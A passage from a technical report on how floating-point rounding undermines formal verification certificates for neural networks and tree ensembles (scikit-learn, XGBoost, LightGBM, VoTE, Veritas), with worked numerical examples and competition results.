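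A network with ReLUs needs one such bound for each case that the solver considers, where each case fixes some neurons as on or off. The cases and their vectors y form a proof. A small independent program can confirm that the cases cover every possibility and that each lower bound is above zero. This check would have rejected MIPVerify's false certificates for the backdoored digit classifier, because they were false in real arithmetic too. The proof must also justify any simplification made before the search, since removing a neuron based on a rounded bound could cause the same error.

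Verification tools do not yet have to produce such proofs in competition. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) note growing research on generating them and describe making them mandatory as a longer-term goal.

Even a perfect proof of this kind doesn't account for rounding in the deployed network. A verifier can account for it by using an encoding that lets each neuron's value vary within an error bound instead of fixing it by an exact equation. FMIPVerify (Yang and colleagues, 2024) combines MILP with an interval-based model of this sort, and Murray lists it among the verifiers that are sound for floating-point execution. Its published tests use images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels and networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

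### Modelling every bit

Bounds on rounding errors are usually too wide because they assume that every error takes its worst value. A verifier can avoid this by describing the deployed computation exactly. It represents each float32 number as 32 bits and each operation as a logical formula that includes the standard's rounding rule. An SMT solver then searches for an input that violates the property. This approach can find the counterexample x = 1 for the toy model with score (2^24 + x) − 2^24. In principle, it is sound and complete for the deployed model.

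The formulas become very large. Long multiplication of two 24-bit significands produces 576 one-bit products before any addition. The first layer of Murray's MNIST model has 784 inputs and 128 neurons, so it performs 100,352 multiplications, or almost 58 million one-bit products. Because the weights are fixed, the solver can eliminate many of these products, but it still has to handle the additions, shifts and rounding, then seven more hidden layers.

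Researchers translate the network into C and use existing software verifiers, as in QNNVerifier and the benchmark by Manino and colleagues. Murray reports that the networks in that benchmark have at most 170,000 parameters, while his smallest model has 216,000, and that the verifiers solve few of the benchmark's instances.

The guarantee covers the C program, with its order of operations and its versions of functions such as the exponential, but not a GPU library that computes the same network differently. Checking every possible order is unrealistic, since there are 34,459,425 ways to group ten numbers in a sum. Bit-precise verification therefore best suits small networks running on fixed software, such as a controller on an embedded processor.

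### Networks with simpler arithmetic

Developers can avoid floating-point rounding by building a network that uses integer arithmetic. If the weights and inputs are 8-bit integers, no product is larger than 128 × 128 = 16,384 in absolute value. A 32-bit integer can hold the sum of up to 131,071 such products without overflowing, so the order of the additions doesn't affect the result. The network still rounds when it scales the sum back to 8 bits, but only once per neuron and by a rule that a verifier can reproduce.

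Fixed-point arithmetic stores every number as a multiple of the same small unit, such as 2^-8. Additions are exact unless they overflow, and rounding a product to the nearest unit causes an error of at most 2^-9, however large the product is. Szász and colleagues call fixed-point arithmetic an "interesting alternative path" because the bounded error would allow verification that is sound for the deployed network.

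Binarised networks restrict their weights, their neuron outputs or both to +1 and −1. Sums of such values are integers, which float32 represents exactly up to 2^24. For example, a neuron connected to every value in a 64 × 64 colour image adds 12,288 numbers. If the pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255 and the weights are ±1, the total is at most about 3.1 million, so float32 computes the sum exactly in any order of addition. Rescaling the pixels to between 0 and 1 first would reintroduce rounding.

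The 2025 competition included three binarised networks for recognising traffic signs. Two of them also have some real-valued parameters, because they use batch normalisation to rescale the sums between layers.

| Image size | Binary parameters | Real-valued parameters | Accuracy on German signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 1,772,896 | 2,368 | 96.45% |
| 48 × 48 | 904,288 | 832 | 95.28% |
| 30 × 30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% |

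The purely binary network is much less accurate, although its input images are also smaller. The real-valued parameters need not cause rounding errors where the network uses only the sign of the rescaled sum. If the network outputs +1 when a·s + b ≥ 0, where a is positive and s is an integer sum, the developer can use exact arithmetic to calculate the smallest s that meets this condition. This only has to be done once, and the software can then compare each sum with that integer.

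Quantising an existing network to integers or binary values changes the function it computes, so a certificate for the original does not apply to the quantised version. Some methods bound the difference between the two over a whole input region, but Murray points out that they assume both versions run in real arithmetic. It is safer to verify the quantised network directly, using the arithmetic it will run in.

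### How the verification competition treats near misses

The annual competition's organisers have to decide whether a counterexample is real when rounding affects the answer. In 2025 they found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They published one set of results with no tolerance and one that accepted any input within 10^-6 of a violation. The table shows the effect on the main track.

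| Tool | Valid certificates, no tolerance | Valid certificates, 10^-6 | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, 10^-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| NNV | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| SobolBox | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

With the tolerance, every tool gained as many incorrect results as it lost certificates, so the lost certificates were the ones now counted as incorrect. Most of these came from SobolBox, but it samples inputs and does not claim that its certificates are sound. The other tools lost 51 certificates in total. These may have been correct, since an input that almost violates a property does not disprove it.

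Ladner and colleagues explain how a tolerance can make contradictory answers both count as correct. Suppose a network returns its input unchanged and the property is that inputs between 0 and 1 give outputs of at most 1. A verifier can prove this, but if the rules accept inputs up to 10^-6 outside that range, another tool can submit 1.000001 as a counterexample.

For 2026, the organisers therefore stopped allowing any tolerance on the input. They kept a tolerance of 10^-4 on the output, only so that tools are not penalised for reporting near misses. These rules protect certificates from spurious counterexamples, but a false certificate can still count as correct when an input changes the label on a GPU and not in the organisers' reference run on a CPU. The output tolerance also does not scale with the network's outputs, so a tool could lose points for a genuine counterexample if the outputs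 are large enough for rounding errors to exceed 10^-4.

A false certificate can also go unnoticed because nobody finds a counterexample. When tools disagree, the rules require any tool that reports a violation to produce a valid counterexample, and if none does, the certificate stands. Some benchmarks therefore have known answers. SoundnessBench, proposed by the α,β-CROWN team, contains only false properties, with counterexamples hidden from standard attacks such as PGD. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles, half of them solvable, into networks, so the correct verdict for each is known.

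Both benchmarks counted towards the 2025 totals above, in which NeuralSAT and CORA together had seven incorrect results with no tolerance. That figure may include violations reported without a counterexample as well as false certificates. The organisers had not yet used the known answers as ground truth, although Kaulen and colleagues say they will explore doing so. A tool with no incorrect results in 2025 may therefore still have mishandled a planted counterexample. The two benchmarks also test for verifier bugs in general rather than rounding errors specifically, so a tool could pass both and still certify a network with a switch or detector neuron.

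## Threshold comparisons in decision trees and what keeps them exact

Integer and binarised networks avoid rounding by keeping their sums within a range that the computer can represent exactly. A single decision tree only compares features with thresholds and returns a stored value. Neither step rounds, so a verifier can reproduce both exactly if it uses the same numbers and the same comparison as the deployed software. Programs that convert, rescale or translate trees often change the numbers or the comparison, and the prediction can then be wrong by far more than an ordinary rounding error.

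### Why a comparison does not round

A comparison returns only true or false, so unlike an addition, it has no numerical result to round. Every finite floating-point number represents one exact real number, so the computer can compare any two of them exactly.

A program can compare a feature with a threshold exactly without floating-point arithmetic. If it reads the bits of non-negative float32 numbers as integers, larger numbers give larger integers: 0.5 gives 1,056,964,608 and 1 gives 1,065,353,216. Negative numbers come out in the opposite order because the format stores the sign separately. *FLInt* (2022) uses this property to speed up random forests. It compares floating-point numbers using only integer and logic operations, and it includes a formal proof that the method is correct.

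Comparing a float32 number with a float64 number is exact too, because every float32 number is also a float64 number. Converting a float64 number to float32 can round it, and most of the failures described below start with such a conversion.

On some processors, a hardware setting can change the result of a threshold comparison by treating numbers below the normal range as zero, as TensorFlow does in Murray's experiments. The test 10^-40 ≤ 0 is false in float32 but true under that setting.

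### Checking one tree

To verify a tree, a program works out which inputs reach each leaf. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, give every node a box, which is a range of values for each feature. The root's box contains all inputs. Suppose a node's range for some feature is (l, r], and the node sends an input left if this feature is at most η. The left child's range is then (l, min(r, η)], and the right child's is (max(l, η), r]. A minimum or maximum is one of the numbers it compares, so every edge of every box is either infinite or one of the tree's thresholds.

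The region under test is also a box if each feature can vary independently between a lower edge a and an upper edge b. An input in the region can reach a leaf exactly when, for every feature,

l < r, l < b and a ≤ r.

For example, suppose a tree first tests x₁ ≤ 0.5 and returns leaf A if true. Otherwise, it tests x₂ ≤ 0.25 and returns leaf B if true and leaf C if false. In the region, x₁ ranges from 0.375 to 0.625 and x₂ from 0.5 to 0.75.

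| Leaf | Range of x₁ | Range of x₂ | Can the region reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to 0.5 | Any | Yes |
| B | Above 0.5 | Up to 0.25 | No |
| C | Above 0.5 | Above 0.25 | Yes |

The verifier issues a certificate if A and C both have the required property, whatever B returns.

If the thresholds and the region's edges are all in the same format as the inputs, this check is sound and complete for the deployed tree. When the three conditions hold for a feature, min(r, b) lies in both ranges. Setting every feature to this value gives an input that the software can receive and that reaches the leaf, so the verifier never reports an impossible counterexample. If the thresholds are in a finer format, a box can contain real numbers but no possible input, so the verifier may raise a false alarm.

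Chen and colleagues show that a program can verify one tree in time proportional to its number of nodes. Their algorithm subtracts feature values from box edges to find the smallest input change that alters the label. These subtractions can introduce rounding error, so a verifier that must give an exact answer for a given radius should compare edges instead of distances. A Euclidean ball is harder to handle because the verifier must add squared distances to check whether the ball touches a box.

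The leaf's value must also reach the user unchanged. Debian's *_tree.pyx*, a copy of the tree code in the machine-learning library scikit-learn 1.7.2, looks up the leaf and returns its float64 value without further arithmetic. XGBoost, a gradient boosting library, does further arithmetic. An example in its documentation trains a single tree on 18 dates written as numbers, such as 20180130. The tree has one threshold, 20180132. Its leaf values are about 0.514 and −0.327, but the model's scores are about −0.179 and −1.020, each about 0.693 lower. Six of the 18 labels are positive, which gives log-odds of about −0.693, so the model evidently adds that constant to every leaf value. A verifier for XGBoost therefore has to reproduce a rounded addition even when there is only one tree.

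With several trees, finding the cells still takes only comparisons. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (2021) describes how VoTE finds them. If VoTE cannot yet settle the property for a region, it picks a tree, splits the region along that tree's boxes, and repeats this on each piece with the remaining trees. Chen and colleagues use the fact that if every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share some inputs, so it is enough to compare boxes in pairs. Rounding occurs when the software adds the leaf values.

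### Matching the numbers and the test

Suppose a node stores the threshold 0.1 in float32 and sends an input left if it is less than the threshold. Neither float32 nor float64 can represent 0.1 exactly. The nearest float32 value is about 0.1000000015, and the nearest float64 value is about 0.100000000000000006. An input of 0.1 stored in float32 equals the threshold, so it goes right. Stored in float64, it is slightly smaller, so it goes left. Both comparisons are exact, but the two formats round the input to different values.

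Changing the test to "less than or equal to" fixes this case but breaks others. For example, 0.7 rounds down in float32, to about 0.699999988.

| Threshold, in float32 | Input | Test for going left | Input in float32 | Input in float64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | x < t | Right | Left |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | x ≤ t | Left | Left |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | x < t | Right | Right |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | x ≤ t | Left | Right |

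The strict test fails when the threshold has rounded up, and the non-strict test fails when it has rounded down.

The choice between < and ≤ also matters when the formats match. If a verifier assumes ≤ but the library uses <, the verifier puts every input that equals a threshold in the wrong box. The boxes of Chen and colleagues include their upper edge, which is right for ≤. For <, they should include the lower edge instead. If all inputs are float32 numbers, a verifier can also replace x < t with x ≤ t′, where t′ is the largest float32 number below t. The two tests agree on every such input, which is useful if the verifier's solver cannot express strict inequalities.

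Software usually represents missing values as "not a number", for which x ≤ t and x > t are both false, so they lie outside every box. Debian's copy of scikit-learn records at each node which branch missing values take. A certificate for a range of numbers does not cover missing values unless the verifier also checks those branches.

### Edges of the region

Users usually describe a region by a centre c and a radius ε, so the verifier has to calculate c − ε and c + ε, and may have to round both. This is harmless if it rounds each exact result once, in the format of the inputs, because rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. If an input x′ is at most c + ε, it is also at most the rounded value of c + ε, so the rounded region still contains it.

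Rounding the radius before computing the region's edges can exclude inputs. For example, suppose the centre is −0.6875 and the radius is 0.7. In float32 the radius becomes about 0.699999988, which puts the upper edge at about 0.012499988 instead of 0.0125. Float32 numbers are much closer together near 0.0125 than near 0.7, and 12 of them lie between the two edges. If the tree has a threshold among them, the verifier can miss a leaf that the true region reaches.

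The remedy is to round outward from the start, including by rounding the radius up. The tool in *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) also rounds its intervals outward. Outward rounding can add an input just outside the requested region, which may prevent a valid certificate, but it cannot produce a false one. The verifier rounds outward only once per feature, so the intervals do not keep widening as they do in a network.

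A library that converts its inputs can still move them out of the region. Suppose a user wants to prove that the XGBoost tree's score stays above −0.5 for every date number within 1 of 20180130. A float64 verifier finds that the largest date, 20180131, is less than the threshold of 20180132. Every input therefore goes left, where the score is −0.179, and the verifier certifies the property. But XGBoost converts its inputs to float32, which cannot represent odd integers of this size. It rounds 20180131 to 20180132, which is not less than the threshold, so in the deployed model the input goes right and gets a score of −1.020, which violates the certified property.

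The verifier can avoid this error by converting the region's edges the same way the library converts inputs. Because rounding preserves order, every converted input then lies between the converted edges. In the example, the upper edge becomes 20180132, so the verifier checks both leaves and does not issue the certificate.

### What the main libraries use

Three widely used libraries apply three different combinations of formats and tests.

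| Library | Inputs | Thresholds | Test for going left | Leaf values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn | float32 | float64 | x ≤ t | float64 |
| XGBoost | float32 | float32 | x < t | float32 |
| LightGBM | float64 | float64 | x ≤ t | float64 |

The scikit-learn row comes from Debian's copy of version 1.7.2, and the XGBoost row from XGBoost's documentation. For LightGBM, another gradient boosting library, the table follows leaves, an independent Go program that runs LightGBM models. According to a comment in its code, the two boosting libraries use different tests. Some LightGBM nodes also treat values within 10^-35 of zero as missing, so a verifier for LightGBM has to check for that option too.

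LightGBM's thresholds are probably float64, though sources disagree. An older version of LightGBM's source code calls the split value "threshold_double", where "double" is the usual name for float64, and mlprodict's *Lightgbm, double, discrepencies* also describes the thresholds as doubles. tidypredict's *Float precision at split boundaries* describes them as 32-bit numbers.

A fourth library, CatBoost, can export a model as C++ code. The exported file contains the function that applies the model, so a verifier's developer can read the exact threshold comparison from it. CatBoost's *C++* documentation describes a function that takes numerical features as float32 and returns a float64 result. According to tidypredict, CatBoost keeps thresholds in float32 and leaf values in float64.

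A verifier therefore cannot use the same settings for every library. VoTE's 32-bit numbers suit XGBoost's thresholds but not scikit-learn's. A verifier that reads scikit-learn's thresholds into float32 must choose carefully how to round them.

### Converting thresholds from scikit-learn

Suppose scikit-learn has learned the threshold 1 − 10^-8. An input of 1 is larger, so it goes right. The float32 number nearest to the threshold is 1, so a converter that rounds to nearest produces a tree that sends the same input left.

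*Tricky detail when converting a random forest from scikit-learn into ONNX* measures this problem on a grid of 40,000 pairs of inputs and thresholds, all extremely close to 1. Rounding the thresholds to the nearest float32 number changed the result for 5.75% of the pairs, and for 6.20% on a similar grid around 10. Leaving both numbers in float64, without scikit-learn's conversion of the input, changed the result for 3.11% of the pairs around 1. The grid contains only near-ties, and real inputs are usually much further from a threshold, so these percentages are not estimates of how often comparisons in a real tree would fail.

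Rounding every threshold down to the largest float32 number that does not exceed it solves the problem. No float32 number lies between the original threshold and the rounded one, so a float32 input falls on the same side of both. In the example, the threshold becomes 0.99999994 and an input of 1 goes right again. The disagreement on the grids fell to 0%. According to the notebook, the ONNX converter for scikit-learn uses this rule.

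A similar adjustment lets a verifier use float64 inputs without rounding them. scikit-learn rounds each input to float32 before comparing it with the threshold, so with a threshold of 1, every input up to 1 + 2^-24 goes left. The verifier gets the same result by comparing the unrounded input with 1 + 2^-24. The notebook's tests of this version on similar grids again showed no disagreements.

### Scaling before the tree

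Many pipelines rescale each feature before passing it to the tree, usually by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. These operations round, so the tree compares rounded values with its thresholds.

ONNX's *Issues when switching to float* describes an example that its developers designed to fail. They generated 10,000 data points with ten features, multiplied the features by different powers of two, and truncated the results to whole numbers. They then trained a scaler and a regression tree of depth 10 in scikit-learn and converted both to ONNX. On the test data, the two versions' predictions differed by up to 191.14. For at least one input, the difference was 4.3 times the size of scikit-learn's prediction.

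The converted pipeline scaled the features in float32, while scikit-learn used float64. Converting the scaler's output to float32 before the tree in scikit-learn did not help, because the two scalers had already given different results. The developers had to run both scalers in float64 and then convert the output to float32. The largest difference then fell to 2.0 × 10^-5, and the largest relative difference to 5.7 × 10^-8. Rounding a leaf value to float32 can cause a relative error of up to 6.0 × 10^-8, so the remaining differences suggest that every test input reached the correct leaf.

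The order of operations can matter as much as the format. The standard converter replaced x / y with x × (1 / y), which rounds twice instead of once. In float64, 49 / 49 is exactly 1, but 49 × (1 / 49) is 0.9999999999999999. A tree that sends inputs below 1 to the left would send only the second value left. In ONNX's *Discrepencies with StandardScaler*, another example designed to fail, the largest difference fell from 322.39 to 3.0 × 10^-5 after the developers replaced the multiplication with a division in float64.

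A verifier does not need to estimate the rounding errors of a scaler that subtracts a constant from a feature and divides by a positive constant, because both operations preserve the order of the inputs, and so does rounding. If the verifier runs the deployed scaler on the two ends of a feature's range, the results enclose every value that the tree can receive for that feature. The verifier has to use the same code as the deployment, since x / y and x × (1 / y) can give different results. The method fails for preprocessing that combines several features into one, because the verifier then has to bound a rounded sum.

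### Small mismatches and near-ties

Differences are usually much smaller when the features are not whole numbers. In 2022, mlprodict, a Python package for experimenting with ONNX models, compared five kinds of tree ensemble with their converted versions. Each ensemble had 50 trees of depth up to 8, and the target values ranged from about −5,645 to 5,686. The table gives the largest difference on 1,000 test inputs for each format in which the converted model ran.

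| Original model | Converted model in float32 | Converted model in float64 |
|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, random forest | 0.0008 | 2.3 × 10^-12 |
| scikit-learn, gradient boosting | 0.0014 | 9.1 × 10^-13 |
| scikit-learn, histogram gradient boosting | 0.0011 | 9.1 × 10^-13 |
| LightGBM | 0.0013 | 4.7 × 10^-5 |
| XGBoost | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |

None of these differences suggests that an input reached a badly wrong leaf, and some of the error comes from adding the trees' values. Using float64 made the conversion more accurate for every model except XGBoost, where the largest difference grew about thirteenfold. XGBoost uses float32, so extra precision moves the converted model further from the original.

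Translating a tree into a database query can also change the number format. tidypredict translates models trained in R so that a database can make the predictions. R and most databases use float64, but some of the original models use float32. tidypredict's documentation gives an example from Cubist, a program that learns rules with similar thresholds. Only one of the model's four thresholds exactly matched a value in the training data. The others had changed slightly in float32. For example, 6.226 had become 6.2259998. The original model treats an input of 6.226 as equal to this threshold and applies the rule for values up to and including it, while a float64 query applies the rule for larger values.

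Tidypredict's developers consider this a minor problem for most uses, because few inputs fall exactly on a threshold. They recommend running the package's comparison test, and using the original model where the predictions must agree exactly. Certification requires exact agreement, since one input on the wrong side of a threshold can make a certificate false. A certificate for the original model therefore does not apply to the query unless someone has shown that the two agree on every input.

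### The argument from continuity

ONNX's documentation explains why converting a tree is riskier than converting a network. A network is usually continuous, so a tiny input error usually changes its output only slightly. For example, rounding an input near 1 to float32 causes an error of at most about 6 × 10^-8. If the output changes by at most 10 per unit of input, this error changes it by at most about 6 × 10^-7, apart from the network's own rounding errors. A tree's output is constant within each box and jumps at the edges, so even a tiny input error can replace one leaf value with another. The size of the jump depends only on those two values. Differences in the last digits of a scaled feature led to errors of 191 and 322 in this way.

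The contrast between networks and trees is weaker for classifiers, because a network's label also jumps when its two highest scores swap order. The attacks on MIPVerify relied on such jumps. But a network's label jumps only where those two scores are almost equal, while a tree's output can jump from a very confident score for one class to a very confident score for another. Requiring a minimum margin between the scores would therefore not catch the error in a tree.

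How often this happens depends on the data. If a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls within 6 × 10^-8 of a given threshold is about one in eight million. The chance can be higher for whole numbers, dates and prices, because their values repeat and a tree may place its thresholds exactly on them. In XGBoost's example, nine of the 18 training dates reach the wrong leaf if a program does not convert them to float32. An attacker who can read the thresholds in the model file can deliberately submit one of them as an input.

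A verifier can still handle these jumps more easily than rounding errors inside a network. An error in a tree's input has the same effect as a small change to that input, which a robustness certificate already covers. If a threshold lies well inside the region, the verifier has checked the leaves on both sides of it, so an input sent to the wrong side still gets a permitted result. Only thresholds very close to the region's edge can cause a false certificate. Widening the region by the largest possible input error removes that risk for a single tree. Jia and Rinard rejected the same remedy for networks, whose layers add rounding errors of their own.

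## Adding up leaf values, where tree ensembles do round

A program that has found the right leaf in every tree still has to add up the leaf values. This sum rounds as the weighted sums in a network do, and a small value can be lost to rounding when it is added along with large values that cancel, as happened in the networks with switches and detector neurons.

### An illustration with three trees

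The made-up ensemble below has one feature, x, which lies between 0 and 1. It predicts the positive class if the sum of the leaf values exceeds 0.5.

| | x below 0.5 | x at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 2^24 | 0 |
| Tree B | 1 | 1 |
| Tree C | −2^24 | 0 |
| Exact sum | 1 | 1 |
| Float32 sum from left to right | 0 | 1 |

In real arithmetic the sum is always 1, so the class is always positive. In float32, 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24 whenever x is below 0.5, so the deployed model predicts the negative class on half of the input range. A verifier that adds exactly, or in float64, certifies the positive class for every x, which is correct for the real-arithmetic model but false for the deployed one. All the comparisons are exact and float32 can represent every leaf value, so the error comes entirely from the addition.

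Some real prediction code adds leaf values this way. Treelite is a library that translates tree ensembles into a common format, and its *Specifying models using model builder* shows C code generated by an older version. The code sets a float32 total to zero, adds one leaf value per tree in order, and then adds a constant. For the three trees above, such code would return 0 when x is below 0.5, unless the compiler reordered the additions.

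There appears to be no published attack that uses rounding to make a tree verifier issue a false certificate. The large values such an attack needs would also be harder to disguise in a tree ensemble than in a network. Zombori and colleagues could spread a large weight over many layers because the layers' weights multiply, but an ensemble only adds its leaf values. For float32 rounding to lose a leaf value of 1, the running total has to reach about 2^24, which requires leaf values averaging about 67,000 even when spread over 250 trees.

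### How large the error can be

For an ensemble trained in the usual way, the error is small and easy to bound. Suppose B trees return the values v₁ to v_B, already in the format of the sum. Adding them takes B − 1 additions, so each value goes through at most B − 1 roundings, whatever the order. The argument for dot products in networks then gives

|computed − exact| ≤ ((1 + u)^(B−1) − 1)(|v₁| + … + |v_B|),

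which is about (B − 1) · u · (|v₁| + … + |v_B|). With 500 trees and leaf values of at most 0.1 in size, the absolute values add up to at most 50. The bound is then about 0.0015 in float32 and 2.8 × 10^-12 in float64.

A certificate holds for every order of addition if the exact score exceeds the decision threshold by more than this bound throughout the region. If the lowest exact score is 0.01 above the threshold, the float32 score is at least 0.0085 above it in any order. A margin of 0.001 would be too small for a proof. If each class has its own sum, rounding can lower the winner's score and raise the runner-up's, so the margin between them must exceed the sum of their error bounds. For the three trees in the illustration, the bound is about 4 and the exact score is only 0.5 above the threshold, so a verifier using the bound would not certify the region below 0.5.

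Murray's certifier for networks uses the same approach, but it also has to track how errors grow from layer to layer. An ensemble has a single sum, and the verifier can read every number in it from the model file. The verifier can also tighten the bound by ignoring leaves that no input in the region can reach.

The verifier needs the exact score for this check, or a safe lower bound on it. A method from *A Second-Moment Theory for Floating-Point Reduction Trees* (2026) would also work here. Its experiments measure errors in float64 sums with Knuth's TwoSum, which returns the rounding error of an addition as a second floating-point number, and then sum these errors using a more accurate routine.

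If the leaf values are float32 numbers, ordinary float64 addition is often exact. Every float32 number of magnitude 2^-24 or more is a multiple of 2^-47, and float64 can represent every multiple of 2^-47 up to 64. In the 500-tree example the total never exceeds 50, so float64 adds the values without rounding in any order, as long as every nonzero leaf value is at least 2^-24 (about 6 × 10^-8) in magnitude.

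The bound assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. *TAO* also derives a probabilistic bound, which treats the errors as independent with an average of zero. The errors then partly cancel, and the total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of additions. For 499 additions, the total is about 22 times smaller than in the worst case. The assumption is reasonable for natural data, but the probabilistic bound gives no protection when an attacker chooses the leaf values.

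An ensemble may have no near-ties. Jia and Rinard's proof that barely certified images always exist relies on the network being continuous, whereas an ensemble's score is a step function with finitely many values. If no cell (a box of inputs that all reach the same leaf in every tree) has an exact score within the error bound of the threshold, rounding cannot put any input's score on the wrong side of the threshold. But a large ensemble can have so many cells that some scores are almost certain to be close to the threshold. With a million different scores between −5 and 5, neighbouring scores are on average 10^-5 apart, far less than the float32 error bound of 0.0015.

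### Computing each cell's score as deployed

Within a cell, the ensemble adds the same constants for every input. A verifier can therefore add them once, in the deployed format and order, and get the deployed model's exact output for the whole cell. The illustration has two cells, with float32 scores of 0 and 1, so the verifier finds the counterexample immediately.

A network verifier cannot do this. Even if every ReLU stays in one state throughout a region, the products in the weighted sums still change with the input, and so do their rounding errors. The verifier has to cover all these sums with an interval or an error bound.

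A tree verifier can pick one input from each cell and run it through the deployed software instead of reimplementing the arithmetic. This also covers any steps after the sum. It works only if the software always returns the same result for a given input, whatever the batch size.

If the comparisons also match the deployed ones, checking every cell in this way is sound and complete for the deployed model, but it is slow when there are many cells. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles*, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani timed VoTE on a random forest with 25 trees of depth 15, trained to predict vehicle collisions. VoTE took 1,637 seconds to check the regions around the test samples when it listed every cell, and 2 seconds when it first bounded the output over larger regions and split only those where the bounds were inconclusive. For a forest of 50 shallower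 trees that recognised digits, the time fell from 21,041 seconds to 91.

### Bounds that follow the deployed order

A verifier that bounds many cells at once can still account for the deployed rounding without an error term, because rounded addition is monotone. If a ≤ a′ and b ≤ b′, then a + b ≤ a′ + b′, and rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so

fl(a + b) ≤ fl(a′ + b′).

Suppose the verifier takes the smallest leaf value each tree can return in the region and adds these minimums in the deployed model's number format and order. At every step, its running total is no larger than the deployed model's, so the final total is a lower bound on every score the deployed model can compute in the region. The largest leaf values give an upper bound in the same way.

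Neither bound needs the outward rounding that Szász and colleagues use for intervals, because a certificate about the deployed model does not require the bounds to contain the exact sum.

The bounds can be loose, because one input may not reach the smallest leaf in every tree. Over the whole range of x in the illustration, the trees' minimums are 0, 1 and −2^24, which gives a lower bound of −16,777,215. The verifier then has to split the range at 0.5. Below 0.5 each tree has only one possible value, so the bound equals the deployed score of 0.

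The verifier has to add the trees' leaf values in the same order as the deployed model. For example, suppose the first tree returns 2^24 and each of three later trees returns at most 1.25. In float32, rounding makes each addition of 1.25 raise the total by 2, so the deployed model can return 2^24 + 6. If the verifier adds the three later values first, it gets 3.75, and adding that to 2^24 gives 2^24 + 4, which is too low to be an upper bound.

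### What three tree verifiers compute

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani chose VoTE's original 32-bit numbers to match scikit-learn and CatBoost, but that precision probably does not match current versions of either library. Both libraries return float64 values, and Treelite's loader for scikit-learn forests also reads leaf values as 64-bit numbers.

This mismatch can produce both false counterexamples and false certificates. In the three-tree illustration, a float32 verifier would report a counterexample that doesn't occur in a float64 library. If tree B returned 1.25 instead of 1, the float32 total below 0.5 would be 2, and the verifier could falsely certify that the score there is at least 1.5.

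*Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* describes a later version of VoTE, which stores leaf values as 64-bit numbers and processes the trees in the order of the model file. That suits scikit-learn better, but VoTE's installation instructions also list XGBoost among the packages for its tests, and XGBoost's leaf values are float32. If the deployed program also adds them in float32, a float64 verifier would certify the three-tree illustration. CAISAR, another verification platform, also stores XGBoost leaf values as 64-bit numbers, which preserves each value but does not reproduce a float32 sum.

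The faster method in VoTE bounds the output of all trees it has not yet split on. Its soundness for the deployed model depends on how the program combines this bound with the leaf values it has already fixed. If the program continues the running total tree by tree, monotonicity applies. If it bounds the remaining trees separately and adds the result at the end, it changes the grouping of the additions. The published description allows either method, and its general version lets the verifier split on the trees in any order.

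The equations behind Veritas do change the grouping. Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, describe a search that chooses one leaf per tree, starting with the first tree. Each partial choice s has a priority

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where g(s) is the sum of the leaf values chosen so far. For each remaining tree, Veritas finds the largest leaf value that is compatible with those choices, and h(s) is the sum of these maximums. The search always extends the choice with the highest priority. When that choice already includes a leaf from every tree, its score is the maximum over the region. If the maximum is below zero, no input in the region can get the positive class.

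The proof requires that f(s) is never lower than the best score the search can reach from s. This holds in real arithmetic, but in floating point, adding the remaining trees separately can make f(s) too low, as in the example with three values of 1.25. The search may then stop at a maximum that is too small, without exploring the choice that leads to a counterexample. The equations do not specify a number format, so the risk in practice depends on the implementation and the size of the leaf values. Adding each remaining tree's maximum to g(s), one tree at a time in the deployed format and order, would remove this risk.

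Veritas can also return an input that attains the score it found. A user can check a reported counterexample by running that input through the deployed model, but no single run can confirm a certificate.

Chen and colleagues treat the leaves as points in a graph and connect two leaves if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of points that are all connected to one another, so a clique with one leaf from every tree corresponds to a cell. Their verifier merges small groups of trees, usually two to four at a time, and adds up the leaf values in each clique within a group. It then adds the largest totals from each group to get an upper bound on the score. Further merging tightens the bound until a single group contains all the trees.

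This grouping can differ from the deployed order even when both use float32. Suppose someone adds a tree that always returns 0 to the front of the illustration. Adding from left to right still gives 0 when x is below 0.5. If the verifier merges the trees in pairs, it computes

(0 + 2^24) + (1 − 2^24) = 2^24 − 16,777,215 = 1.

Every step is exact in float32, so the verifier certifies the positive class for x between 0 and 0.25, where the deployed model predicts the negative class.

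Chen and colleagues usually stop before merging all the trees, which gives a looser bound that may absorb some rounding error. On nine standard datasets, their average certified radius for ordinary XGBoost models was between 66% and 100% of the exact radius. This slack is unreliable, since it was almost zero on MNIST and is zero if the region lies within one cell.

With more than two classes, their verifier compares two classes at a time. It flips the sign of one class's leaf values and adds both sets of trees in a single sum, while the deployed model adds each class separately and picks the highest score. The single sum accounts for which leaves can occur together, which tightens the bounds. But suppose one class gets 2^24 and 1 from its trees, and another gets 2^24 and 0. The first class's exact lead is 1, but in float32 both scores round to 2^24. To make the comparison sound for the deployed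 model, the verifier could require a lead larger than the rounding errors of both class sums and of its own calculation.

### Averages, base scores and probabilities

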